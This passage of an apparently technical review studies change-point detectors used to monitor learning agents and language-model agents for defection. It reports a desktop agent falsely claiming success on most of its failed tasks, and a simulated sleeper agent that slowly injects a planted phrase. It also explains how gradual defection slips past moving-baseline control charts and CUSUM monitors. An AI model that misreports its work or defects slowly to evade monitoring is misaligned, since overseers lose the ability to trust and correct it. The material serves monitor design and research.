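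OPS-DeMo handles gradual learning poorly because the counterpart may spend many rounds playing policies that fall between those in the bank. If no policy in the bank fits, all the running errors can rise to the threshold, and the observer then switches from one wrong policy to another. R-max# avoids this by relearning on a timer, but, like BPR+, it may finish a model only after the counterpart has changed strategy.

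Exploration can make the problem worse. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that some exploratory moves may cause the opponent to switch strategy. Two players who both explore may therefore keep setting off each other's detectors. AWESOME avoids this in self-play only because all copies follow the same schedule and restart together. DiGiovanni and Tewari's guarantee does not cover games between copies of TSMG, and they list performing well in such games and against adaptive opponents as open problems.

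## False alarms when the watched system is still changing

Two experiments from 2026 tested detectors on data streams that were already changing before the change the detectors were meant to catch. In the first, two agents were still learning a task together. In the second, language models' answers were already getting worse from the first turns of a conversation.

### A team in training

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message. The listener sees the message and several landmarks, then moves. Both receive the same reward, based on how close the listener gets to the right landmark, so they have to learn a shared code. Training lasted 40,000 episodes of 25 steps. At episode 20,000, the reward rule changed to make the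 landmark farthest from the original goal the target.

The detector uses only the return, the total reward of an episode. It first averages the last eight returns:

A_e = (R_e + R_(e−1) + ... + R_(e−7)) / 8,

where R_e is the return of episode e. It then computes a moving variance, which measures how much this average has been jumping about:

V_e = β(A_e − A_(e−1))² + (1 − β)V_(e−1), with β = 2/3.

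Steady improvement adds little to V, because each step is small and the formula squares it. This filters out some learning drift, but it would also filter out a gradual defection.

The last stage is KSWIN, a test for data streams from *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020). It compares the ten latest values with ten drawn at random from the fifteen before them. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, over all levels x, between the shares of the two samples at or below x. KSWIN raises an alarm when this statistic exceeds √(−ln α / 10), which is 0.92 at the chosen significance level of α = 0.0002. Because each sample has ten values, the statistic is a multiple of 0.1 and must reach 1 to trigger an alarm, which happens only when every value in one sample is above every value in the other.

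Saberi Khomami and Vassileva compared the full pipeline with two shorter versions. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Input to the window test | Delay | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed returns | 104 episodes | 298 | 286 |
| Moving variance of smoothed returns (full pipeline) | 251 episodes | 11 | 11 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 episodes, in one run of three | 0 | 0 |

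The delays varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 77 episodes for smoothed returns and 196 for the full pipeline. The results were similar in a second scenario, where the landmarks changed colour instead, which hardly affected the average return. Smoothed returns gave 300 early alarms and a delay of 52 episodes, while the full pipeline gave 8 early alarms and a delay of 262 episodes. Raw returns again led to a detection in only one of three runs.

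### Delays that chance could explain

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva interpret these results as a trade-off between speed and stability, but a comparison with chance suggests that two of the three detectors performed worse than this interpretation implies.

If returns were independent and nothing changed, the ten latest values would all lie above or all below the ten earlier ones in 2 of 184,756 cases, or about 0.2 false alarms per 20,000 episodes. Raw returns produced one early alarm in the six runs of both scenarios, close to the expected 1.3. Three runs would have about a 50% chance of at least one accidental alarm after the change, so the single detection at 18,424 episodes is weak evidence that the test can find the change at all.

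Smoothing breaks the assumption of independence. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns, so ten consecutive averages tend to be all above or all below earlier ones even when nothing has changed. Learning drift may add to the effect, although the detector raised almost no alarms on the raw returns, which contained the same drift. With smoothed returns it raised an alarm every 67 episodes on average before the change, and at nearly the same rate afterwards. Someone who started watching at an arbitrary moment would therefore wait about 67 episodes for the next alarm. The measured delays of 104 and 52 episodes are no better than that, so the detector's apparent speed is probably unrelated to the change.

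The full pipeline does better. Its early alarms came about 1,870 episodes apart in the reward scenario. If alarms came at random at that rate, three delays would average 251 episodes or less in under 1% of cases. It is less clear what the detector responded to. A sudden fall in returns passes through the eight-episode average in eight episodes, and V then drops back quickly. An alarm about 250 episodes later more likely reflects unsteady returns while the agents relearned their code.

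The results depend heavily on the settings. The next table shows the colour scenario with other values of β and other window lengths. The last column gives the average gap between early alarms.

| Window | β | Delay | Alarms before the change | Gap between early alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 142 episodes | 44 | 450 episodes |
| 8 | 0.67 | 262 episodes | 8 | 2,400 episodes |
| 8 | 1.00 | no detection | 0 | – |
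| 5 | 0.67 | 674 episodes | 21 | 940 episodes |
| 10 | 0.67 | 1,100 episodes | 8 | 2,400 episodes |

A lower β gives V a longer memory, which speeds up detection but multiplies early alarms, as expected. Changing the window length did not produce the same trade-off. Shortening it from eight episodes to five increased both the delay and the number of early alarms, and lengthening it to ten quadrupled the delay without reducing early alarms. With three runs per setting, much of this may be noise. The eight-episode window also looks best on the same runs that supply the colour results, so those results may overstate the method's performance. The reward scenario, however, used the same settings on different runs and gave almost the same delay.

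Even the best version raised about eleven alarms before anything had changed. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Raab and colleagues did not consider false positives critical for their classifier, because an alarm only makes it retrain on recent data, which they argue does no harm. An observer that withdraws cooperation at each alarm, however, would have done so about eleven times while its partner was still learning.

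In this experiment, the task changed and both agents kept learning, but neither had begun to act against the other. Because the two share one reward, a fall in returns looks the same whether the speaker has changed its messages, the listener has stopped following them or the rules are new. Xie points out that in language-model systems, drift can also come from prompts, the retrieval system, tools or user feedback. To find out which agent changed, an observer would have to compare the speaker's messages for each colour, and the listener's moves after each message, with earlier ones.

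*DARLING* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning in changing environments, keeps separate detectors for the reward from each action in each situation and for the situation that follows. It tests for changes during scheduled probing episodes, apart from ordinary learning. The separate detectors could help distinguish a new reward rule from new behaviour. The scheduled probes keep the observer's own learning out of the data, but not the counterpart's.

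### Dialogues that decline from the first turn

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, studied 100-turn conversations in which a language model tracks something such as a budget or the stock of several warehouses. Each turn reports new events and asks a question with an exact answer. In 12 of the 30 conversations for each model, the questions stayed equally difficult. In the other 18, the difficulty changed at set turns, and a detector should have raised an alarm within 33 turns of a change.

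The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, which Şenol acknowledges are not the strongest available. Given the full conversation, all three fell from about 60% correct answers in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions stayed easy. Given a verified summary of the current state instead, they still answered 82% to 86% of the easy questions correctly in turns 21 to 100.

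Users of such a model usually have no answer key, so Şenol also tested three measures that don't need one. Consistency measures how well several answers to the same question agree, coherence measures how well consecutive reasoning steps avoid contradicting each other, and stability measures how similar the wording is across repeated replies. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, while coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, mostly after accuracy had collapsed. A model that has the wrong stock figure can still reason from it without contradiction and give similar replies each time, so an observer who watches for erratic behaviour will find less of it as the answers get worse.

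The early decline also ruined the calibration. For each detector, Şenol chose the most sensitive threshold that set off an alarm in no more than 5% of the stationary dialogues. But with the full conversation in view, the stationary dialogues were collapsing too. Most configurations that tracked accuracy had no threshold that met the target, and detectors that tracked the other measures found at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

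The dialogues with verified summaries have no such collapse, so they allow a fairer test. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. One rule, which ran CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns, caught the change in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. Another compared coherence with a baseline. It signalled in 11 of 18 dialogues with a change for Llama and 16 of 18 for Gemma, but also in 6 of 12 stationary dialogues for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma. For Llama, it signalled in 61% of the dialogues with a change and 50% of those without, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a change.

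CUSUM did poorly partly because of its design. The monitor had to fill a 20-turn window and then ignored the first 20 window values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. In a later re-analysis, Şenol dropped the window and compared each value with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30, again using thresholds from GPT-4o-mini. CUSUM on accuracy caught 14 of 18 changes with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. It raised no alarms in the 12 stationary GPT-4o-mini dialogues used to set the threshold, but raised three in the stationary Llama dialogues. CUSUM on coherence caught only 5 of 18 changes with Llama and 8 of 18 with Gemma, and with both models its alarms usually came later than those for accuracy.

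These counts are too small to establish the false-alarm rate. If none of n stationary dialogues sets off an alarm, the true rate may be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 22% for 12 dialogues. An observer needs 59 stationary dialogues in a row without an alarm to show that the rate is below 5%.

A single dialogue also holds little evidence about a change. For a window of W turns pooled over m dialogues, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has an 80% chance of catching a drop δ in accuracy only if

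δ ≥ (1.64σ0 + 0.84σ1) / √(mW),

where σ0 and σ1 are the standard deviations of one right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop. From 80% accuracy and with a window of 20 turns, the smallest such drop is 24 percentage points in one dialogue and 10 points in six pooled dialogues. Repeated testing from turn 34 to turn 100 raises the first figure to 38 points. The real detectors needed still more in simulation, about 50 points for a single dialogue, while the scheduled changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30.

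### CUSUM on agents that use tools

Two other studies from 2026 applied CUSUM to agents that were not learning during the test, which shows how well calibration can work when normal behaviour is stable. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks, but it also claimed success on 64 of the 71 it failed, so its own reports were an unreliable sign of whether it had succeeded.

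At each step, Kumar and colleagues' monitor adds up six standardised signals, such as the number of tokens the agent writes, how unusual the next screen is, and how often the agent says that it will try a different approach. CUSUM accumulates this score minus 0.5. To set the threshold, they use only successful runs, starting with a strict threshold and lowering it step by step as long as a binomial test confirms that the false-alarm rate is within the limit. The chosen threshold keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with 95% confidence, provided that later runs resemble the calibration runs. The method needs no examples of failure, so it suits an observer who has never seen a particular counterpart defect.

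| Limit on false alarms | Threshold | Successful runs with an alarm | Failures caught | Median steps between alarm and end of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.7 | 2.4% | 28% | 42 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 6.6% | 42% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 15.9% | 61% | 19 |

In the theory for independent observations, each halving of the false-alarm rate raises the threshold by the same amount. Here, lowering the false-alarm limit from 20% to 10% raises the threshold by 11.5, and lowering it to 5% raises it by another 25.7. Some successful runs are probably so long and awkward that the sum climbs almost as it does in failed runs.

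On runs that Kumar and colleagues kept out of the calibration, the monitor caught 41% of failures at the 10% limit, while an alarm that went off after a fixed number of steps caught 34%. The monitor missed failures that ended quickly and without odd behaviour. It caught 61% of failures in tasks with several applications, but none of the five in the media player and the word processor.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies CUSUM to prediction errors. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict three features of the next step: the content of the output, the model's uncertainty and the type of action. CUSUM adds up the errors for each feature separately, and the alarm goes off when the highest sum exceeds a threshold. That threshold is based on the highest values reached in healthy validation runs.

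Across sets of runs, the detection rate ranged from 48% to 100% for agents stuck in a loop and from 0% to 20% for agents working from a wrong document. Dubey also reports that every monitor based on the surprise of single steps missed slow drift away from the goal, because each step remains easy to predict from the last. A partner who defects gradually would be hard to detect for the same reason.

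Simple factual checks did better than the CUSUM monitor on one set of runs. Recomputing an agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 11 of those 63 runs.

### Moving a threshold to another system

Dubey calibrated a monitor on one language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of healthy runs. A failed run scored higher than a healthy one in only 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, this rose to 89%. The network trained on the old agent evidently treated the new agent's normal steps as errors, and the sum climbed as it does in the worked example when a partner explores too much.

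A smaller change can also raise the false-alarm rate, which tripled when Kumar and colleagues replaced only their agent's planning model with a stronger one. The monitor still ranked failures above successes in 72% of comparisons, so its scores remained somewhat informative even though the threshold had become mostly unreliable.

Some thresholds still work on a different kind of system. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance, had a false-alarm target of 5%. Its thresholds were set on machines that wear out smoothly, and the false-alarm rate averaged 4.0% on machines that switch between regimes. However, one repetition reached 6.1%, and the guarantee does not cover a change in the type of machine, so an observer could not have known beforehand that the thresholds would work. The factual checks in Dubey's study were easier to transfer because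 they have no threshold. Without any adjustment, they caught all 110 failures of Llama 3.1 8B and raised no alarm in its 10 correct runs. An observer can use such checks on a counterpart's explicit promises, but not on its general goodwill.

Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but does not ensure that alarms come early enough. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, monitored three language models for when a response falls into endless repetition. They set a separate threshold for each model, with a 5% limit on false alarms. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began in two of the models, but after it began in the third, Mistral 7B.

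With false alarms limited to 10%, *PrefixGuard* (2026), another monitor for language-model agents, caught 84% of failures on one benchmark in its clearest case, but at most 31% and 25% on two others. It never raised an alarm in 25 of 48 test runs, including all 12 on a benchmark of web tasks. Successful agents on that benchmark had reached the highest risk level so often that raising an alarm even at that level would have exceeded the false-alarm limit.

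A threshold from one system is therefore little more than a starting value for another. To use it with confidence, an observer needs records of the new agent behaving normally, and confirming a 5% limit on false alarms takes 59 records without an alarm. An agent that is still learning cannot provide these one after another, because its normal behaviour will have changed before the last record is complete. An observer who deals with many copies of the same agent at the same stage of training could collect the records in parallel.

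## Language-model agents that learn from one another

If an agent's normal behaviour keeps changing, an observer can keep the baseline current by comparing each new observation only with recent ones. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tried this on a group of language-model agents that exchange answers. The moving baseline avoided most of the false alarms that a fixed one caused, but it also adjusted to an agent that defected slowly.

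### Five agents with memories

Each of the five agents consists of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and a memory of questions and answers. The group deals with 50 questions, 40 of which have answers that never change. The other ten stand for questions such as what the weather is today, and their answers have a 4% probability of changing at each step, or about once in 25 steps. Every agent starts with the answers to eight fixed questions and two changing ones, and no two agents start with the same answers. When an answer changes, only the agent that started with that question receives the new answer directly, so the others have to ask.

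At each step, every agent picks another at random and asks it five questions, preferring questions it has not asked for a while. The asking agent stores any substantive reply. When an agent has to answer a question, it retrieves the three most relevant entries from its memory and passes them to the model, which has instructions to return the stored answer or reply that it does not know. The agents therefore learn new facts, but the model and its instructions stay the same.

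An entry's relevance is its similarity to the question plus a bonus of e^(−0.05a), where a is the entry's age in steps. The bonus halves about every 14 steps, so a recent answer outranks an old one to the same question. Agents in a comparison group had no such bonus and kept the first answer they learned. Their accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance, while agents that updated their memories stayed well above that. An agent in this system has to change its answers to remain useful, so an observer who treated every change as defection would punish agents for updating correctly.

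### One number per step

The monitor sends questions to every agent and reduces the replies to a single number per step. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor averages these lists over repeated replies to the same question, giving one table per agent per step. It then measures the distance between every pair of tables, including those from the same agent at different steps, and places the tables on a line so that the gaps between them match the distances as closely as possible.

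The group at each step is a set of five points on this line. The monitor compares these sets for every pair of steps and places the steps on a second line in a similar way. A step's position on the second line is the number the monitor tracks. Two steps get similar numbers if the group answered similarly at both.

An observer deciding how to respond to a change cannot tell from this number whether the answers got better or worse. The number also describes the whole group, so an alarm does not identify the agent responsible. Separate charts for each agent could identify it, but five charts raise up to five times as many false alarms as one.

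Helm and colleagues calculated the numbers after each run had ended, using all its steps. The value at step 400 therefore depends partly on what the agents did later. A monitor working in real time would have to fix the scale from a reference period and fit each new step to it. Helm and colleagues describe this version but did not test it. An agent that was already defecting during the reference period would distort the scale.

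### Fixed and moving limits

The monitor raises an alarm when the latest value lies more than k standard deviations from the mean of a baseline period. Like Shewhart's chart, it tests each value separately. Helm and colleagues compared a fixed baseline of steps 100 to 300 with a moving baseline of the last 200 steps.

With the fixed baseline, the group's number drifted below the early mean as the agents kept learning, and it repeatedly crossed the lower limit although no agent had defected. Like the early turns of Şenol's declining dialogues, the early steps were a poor baseline because they did not represent normal behaviour later on. Raising k would only have postponed the false alarms. With the moving baseline, the limits followed the drift and the number stayed mostly within them.

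### A sleeper agent among the five

To test detection, Helm and colleagues made one of the five agents a sleeper agent, which behaved normally until step 400 and then sometimes replied with a planted phrase instead of an answer from its memory. The probability of such a reply rose to 75%, within 10 steps in the fast version and over 800 steps in the slow one. The other agents stored the phrase as if it were an answer and could pass it on.

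The fast defection produced a sharp jump in the number and several alarms in a row, even with limits of three standard deviations. In the slow version, the number rose gradually and stayed largely within the limits, which rose with it. The slow defection also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy declined steadily and settled at a lower level than after the fast defection, when it dropped sharply and then partly recovered.

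Helm and colleagues then simulated 100 runs each of no defection, fast defection over 100 steps and slow defection over 800 steps. Fast defection caused clear peaks in the share of runs with an alarm at limits of two, three and five standard deviations. Slow defection caused fewer alarms at every setting, and with limits of five standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no defection. These results give the frequency of alarms at each step, but not the average run length or the detection delay.

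Several hundred simulations with a language model would have been too expensive, so Helm and colleagues used a simple rule for the repeated runs. An agent returned the stored answer if it had one and otherwise said it did not know. When the planted phrase came up for the question, the agent repeated it 80% of the time, a rate taken from the behaviour of the language-model agents. Accuracy was nearly identical in the two kinds of simulation. The substitution is reasonable for agents that only look up answers. Neither kind of simulation includes agents that plan, use tools or run on different models, and such agents may spread a false answer faster or reject it.

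Further simulations used the same rule with groups of up to 100,000 agents. With 50 questions, a single sleeper eventually planted its phrase in every other agent's memory, regardless of group size. In groups of 1,000 or more, the moving chart raised 1.4 to 1.8 times as many alarms as in matched groups without a sleeper. That difference was statistically significant over 30 pairs of runs, but an observer usually has only one group to watch and no sleeper-free copy to compare it with. With 500 questions and 100 sleepers, the phrase often reached more than half of the other agents without a significant rise in alarms, although several of these comparisons rest on four alarms or fewer.

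A practical monitor could do better than the chart did in this simulation. No honest agent had a reason to produce the planted phrase, so an observer who read the replies could have caught the sleeper early. An observer with the correct answers could have noticed the fall in accuracy. The chart missed the slow defection because it used neither kind of information and measured only how far the group had moved from its own recent past.

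### How a moving baseline absorbs a change

Suppose the group's number shifts by a fixed amount and stays there. At first, all 200 values in the window come from before the shift, so the new values stand out. Each step replaces one old value with a new one. After 200 steps the window contains only new values, and the latest value is no further from the window's mean, in standard deviations, than it would have been before the shift. Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm probability is then exactly the ordinary false-alarm rate again, if the shift changes only the average.

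In practice the shift disappears from view much sooner. Helm and colleagues treat the standard deviation of the window as roughly constant during the 200 steps, but a mixture of old and new values has a larger spread than either alone, which widens the limits. Suppose the shift is very large compared with the noise and a fraction f of the window is new. The latest value is then (1 − f) of the shift away from the window's mean, and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)) of the shift. The alarms stop when

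(1 − f) = k√(f(1 − f)), or f = 1/(1 + k²).

With limits of three standard deviations, this happens when a tenth of the window is new. The table gives the longest possible burst of alarms for a window of 200 steps, next to the false-alarm rate from Helm and colleagues' formula. Both columns assume independent values with normally distributed noise.

| Limit (k) | Steps with a false alarm | Longest burst after a very large shift |
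|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 40 steps |
| 3 | 0.31% | 20 steps |
| 5 | about 1 in 750,000 | 8 steps |

An observer who dismisses a short burst of alarms as noise may therefore get no second warning. Smaller shifts may not produce any warning. On the same assumptions, a lasting shift of one standard deviation produces about one alarm in 200 steps with k = 3, compared with 0.6 by chance alone.

CUSUM does better because it adds up small deviations, but it too fails if it measures them from a moving baseline. Suppose the detector looks for a shift of known size in normally distributed values and compares each one with the average of the last w. Just after the change, its average step is D, the KL divergence, as it would be with a fixed baseline. When a fraction f of the window is new, the average step has fallen to D(1 − 2f), if one ignores the wider spread. It reaches zero when the window is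 half full and is negative after that. By then the sum has gained wD/4 on average, so the detector can be expected to catch the shift only if

wD/4 ≥ h.

The window has to be at least four times h/D, the first-order delay of ordinary CUSUM. With a window of 200 steps and a threshold of ln 1,000 = 6.91, D has to be at least 0.14, which corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation. A CUSUM detector with a correct fixed baseline would detect a shift half that size in about 220 steps. With the moving baseline, the sum rises by only about 1.6 before it starts to fall, so an alarm is very unlikely.

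A longer window lets more evidence accumulate, but the baseline then follows legitimate learning more slowly and false alarms return. The best length depends on how fast the counterpart normally learns compared with how fast it might defect. Helm and colleagues suggest running the simple chart and CUSUM side by side, since one may catch a change that the other misses, but they did not test the combination.

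### What is proved and what is conjectured

Helm and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a gradual enough defection can shift the group's behaviour by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the moving chart's alarm rate as close as desired to its ordinary false-alarm rate.

One of these conditions is that, without defection, the tracked numbers are independent and all come from the same distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this was not true even in their own simulation, but they expect the result to extend to numbers that depend on one another only over short periods. Other conditions concern how much each act of defection shifts the number, and they assume these rather than derive them from the agents' behaviour.

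The proof also leaves out learning, because it assumes a constant distribution. If normal behaviour really were constant, an observer with a fixed baseline would catch even a slow defection once it had moved the average past the limits. Learning rules out that solution, for a reason that is separate from the proof and simpler. If legitimate learning moves the average by more than k standard deviations, the probability that a well-calibrated fixed chart raises an alarm at any given step approaches 1.

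Together the two results describe a tradeoff between adaptivity (tolerating legitimate learning) and security (detecting harmful drift). Helm and colleagues present this as a theorem, but it covers only their fixed and moving charts. They also conjecture that, "under appropriate regularity conditions", no monitor of any kind can have both properties against every possible adversary. Nobody has yet specified those conditions.

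The argument for the conjecture is strongest for monitors that estimate their baseline only from recent data. Such a monitor gives the same output if all the recent values, including the latest, shift by the same amount, so it has no record of how far the counterpart has moved in total. A monitor could keep that record and still avoid flagging learning if it had another way to detect it. Helm and colleagues expect the tradeoff to persist even for observers who can see an agent's reasoning, tool calls or changes to its memory, but they call this an open question.

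Xie suggests looking for changes in how a system's behaviour depends on its past, instead of changes in the behaviour alone. For the five agents, an observer would predict each agent's next answer from the answers it has received. An honest agent's answers would keep changing but match the predictions, so learning would cause few alarms. A sleeper's planted phrase would not match, however slowly its frequency rose. The observer would need access to the agents' conversations, which the chart does not use.

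### Harmless changes that the observer can describe

The best answer to the conjecture is a detector that can ignore the nuisance changes Xie and colleagues mention because it has a model of harmless change. Lau and Tay (2019) developed one for machines in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*. A motor bearing's vibration changes when the load on the motor changes, which is harmless, and also when the bearing develops a fault. The detector should raise an alarm only for the fault, whichever change comes first.

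For an observer of another agent, learning takes the place of the new load and defection the place of the fault. The model then needs four distributions:

| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | f0 | fL |
| Defecting | f1 | f1L |

The counterpart may learn, defect, do both in either order or do neither, and the observer does not know when either change will happen. The fourth distribution, which describes behaviour after both changes, matters because an agent that has learned may defect differently from one that has not.

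Lau and Tay's statistic compares the best harmful explanation of the recent observations with the best harmless one. For the observations from a possible change point s up to the present, the evidence for defection is

ln [ max(∏ f1(X_i), ∏ f1L(X_i)) / max over j of ( ∏ f0(X_i) for i < j × ∏ fL(X_i) for i ≥ j ) ].

In the numerator, the counterpart has been defecting since s, whether or not it had already learned. In the denominator, it has never defected, and learning may have begun at whichever moment j fits the data best. The detector calculates this ratio for every starting point s within a window of recent observations and raises an alarm when the largest value reaches the threshold h. If the counterpart has only learned, the denominator's assumptions fit the new behaviour well, so the ratio stays low.

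This detector has an average run length of at least e^h/2, regardless of whether or when the harmless change occurs. The argument resembles the gambler's bet from the first section. The denominator is at least as large as the true probability of the observations, because the moments it covers include the right one. The evidence is therefore never higher than it would be if the observer knew when the learning had begun, and a bet at those true odds would be fair. The factor of one half arises because each of the two harmful explanations in the numerator can cause a false alarm. To guarantee an average run length of at least 1,000 observations, the observer sets h to ln 2,000 = 7.60 instead of ln 1,000 = 6.91.

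For a high threshold h, the worst-case delay is at most about h/I, where I is the smallest of the four KL divergences between a defecting distribution and a cooperating one. The window must be longer than h/I so that the evidence has time to reach the threshold. Lau and Tay prove that no detector with the same run length can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay, as long as D(f1‖fL) is larger than at least one of the other three divergences. Roughly, a counterpart that defects before learning must not look too much like one that has learned and still cooperates. If this condition fails, the guarantees on run length and delay still hold, but the proof that the delay is the best possible no longer applies.

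The condition holds whenever the harmless change moves the average of normally distributed values and the harmful one changes their spread. In one simulation, the harmless change moved the average from 0 to 2 and the harmful one raised the variance from 1 to 10. The evidence stayed low after the harmless change alone and grew by about 3.3 per observation after the harmful one.

A more obvious approach has two stages. The observer first looks for any change and classifies it. If the change looks like learning, the observer adopts the new baseline and then looks for defection from it. But if defection looks more like learning than like the old baseline, the first stage will tend to accept it as learning, and the second stage may then never raise an alarm. In simulations, Lau and Tay's detector had shorter delays than the two-stage method when false alarms had to be rare. Many of the opponent-modelling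 algorithms described earlier have a similar weakness, because they relearn their model after each alarm and treat whatever behaviour they find as the new baseline.

Lau and Tay also made test signals by joining recordings of healthy and faulty motor bearings, because recordings of a real bearing failing during use are hard to obtain. Their detector was only one to four observations faster than the other methods, since a faulty bearing differs so much from a healthy one that every method detected the change quickly. Lau and Tay say a simpler method may be good enough for such obvious faults.

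### Learning that overshoots defection

*Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler version in which only one change occurs, either harmful or merely "confusing", and the observer knows the distribution for each. Its detectors keep CUSUM's one-line updates, so they need far less computation than Lau and Tay's.

An invented example shows why ordinary CUSUM can fail here. Suppose a counterpart's messages average 100 words, with a standard deviation of 30. The average falls to 40 if the counterpart learns a shorthand, and to 70 if it begins to withhold information. The observer could run one CUSUM that compares withholding with the baseline, or another that compares it with shorthand. The table gives the average step of each, assuming that message lengths are normally distributed.

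| What the counterpart does | Withholding against baseline | Withholding against shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| Sends normal messages | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Uses shorthand | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Withholds information | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The first detector's score rises three times as fast when the counterpart learns shorthand as when it withholds information, because a 40-word shorthand message differs more from a normal 100-word message than a withholding message does. With a threshold of 6.91, the detector raises a false alarm after about five shorthand messages. The second detector does not respond to shorthand but raises a false alarm after about five normal messages.

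Running both sums from the start and waiting until both are above the threshold doesn't help either. After 100 normal messages, the second sum is about 150. If the counterpart then learns shorthand, the second sum falls by only 0.5 per message and takes almost 300 messages to drop below the threshold. The first sum rises above the threshold after five messages, so the method raises a false alarm.

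Chen and colleagues propose two solutions. Successive CUSUM starts the second sum only after the first has crossed its threshold. In the example, the first sum detects that messages have become shorter, and the second then tests whether the cause is withholding or shorthand. Joint CUSUM runs both sums at once but resets the second to zero whenever the first returns to zero, so the second cannot build up a large value during normal behaviour. Each sum stops changing once it crosses its threshold, and the alarm is raised when both have crossed.

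With both thresholds at ln γ, each method has an average run length of at least γ, both when nothing changes and when the harmless change occurs. For high thresholds, the delay of successive CUSUM is at most about

ln γ / D(f1‖f0) + ln γ / D(f1‖fL),

because the detector has to collect its evidence twice. That comes to about 28 messages in the example. Joint CUSUM collects both kinds of evidence at the same time and could need about half as many. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method with the same guarantee can have a worst-case delay much below

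ln γ / min(D(f1‖f0), D(f1‖fL)),

or about 14 messages here. Successive CUSUM therefore takes at most about twice as long as the best possible detector.

The hard case is when defection lies between the baseline and the learned behaviour, as the 70-word messages do. In all other cases, Chen and colleagues consider a single CUSUM sufficient, because one of the two CUSUMs has an average step of zero or less both before the change and after learning. An observer should still check the run length, because in the worked example of the prisoner's dilemma, exploration at 15% left the average step negative but made false alarms far more frequent. The second CUSUM, which compares defection with exploration, is the detector with the 15% baseline from that example, and its first-order delay matches Chen and colleagues' limit.

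### When learning and defection look alike

With these detectors, a monitor can tolerate one known kind of learning and still catch defection. They don't disprove the conjecture, which concerns every possible adversary, because the lower limit on the delay depends on D(f1‖fL) and grows without bound as defection comes to resemble learning. Suppose shorthand reduced the average message to 73 words instead of 40. Withholding would then differ from shorthand by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and even the best detector would need about 1,400 messages to detect it. If the two distributions are identical, no detector that relies on those observations can separate them.

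The observer also has to know in advance how learning will change the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues assume that all the distributions are known. Lau and Tay's extension allows for defection with unknown details, such as an unknown change in variance, but it still requires an exact description of the harmless change. That requirement is reasonable for a motor whose load an engineer can change at will, but it is harder to meet for an agent whose learning depends on what other agents tell it.

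Both methods treat the harmless change as a single jump. The five agents in Helm and colleagues' simulation never finish learning, because the correct answers keep changing. An observer could add many intermediate stages to the list of harmless behaviours, but by Ram and Ramdas's result the delay then depends on the harmless behaviour most similar to defection. Tolerating more kinds of learning makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles defection.

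Honest agents in the same group may be an unreliable baseline for harmless change. They learn from the same conversations as the suspected agent, but they may also absorb what a defector tells them, as the planted phrase shows, and their behaviour then shifts in the same direction. Copies that never talk to the suspected agent would be a cleaner comparison, provided they receive the same legitimate news from another source.

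Adding a second kind of observation often helps more than improving the detector. In the case where shorthand averages 73 words, suppose the observer also checks whether each message contains a fact the counterpart is known to have. If the fact is missing from 2% of normal and shorthand messages but from 30% of messages from a counterpart that withholds information, each message adds about 0.58 units of evidence on average, and the first-order delay falls from about 1,400 messages to 12.

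## Testing whether players still play an equilibrium

An observer who knows the payoffs of a game can look for defection without specifying in advance what form it would take. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) tests whether any player could have earned more by acting differently. The baseline is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The observer doesn't need to know which equilibrium the players have settled on.

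### A bet that cannot gain at equilibrium

Gauthier and colleagues rescale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. After each round, they compare what a player earned with what one fixed alternative action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

X = payoff of the action played − payoff of the alternative.

At equilibrium, the average of X is zero or positive for every player and every alternative. Checking single actions is enough, because a random mixture of actions cannot have a higher average payoff than the best action in it.

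Now suppose a gambler bets against the equilibrium. The gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each round by

1 − λX,

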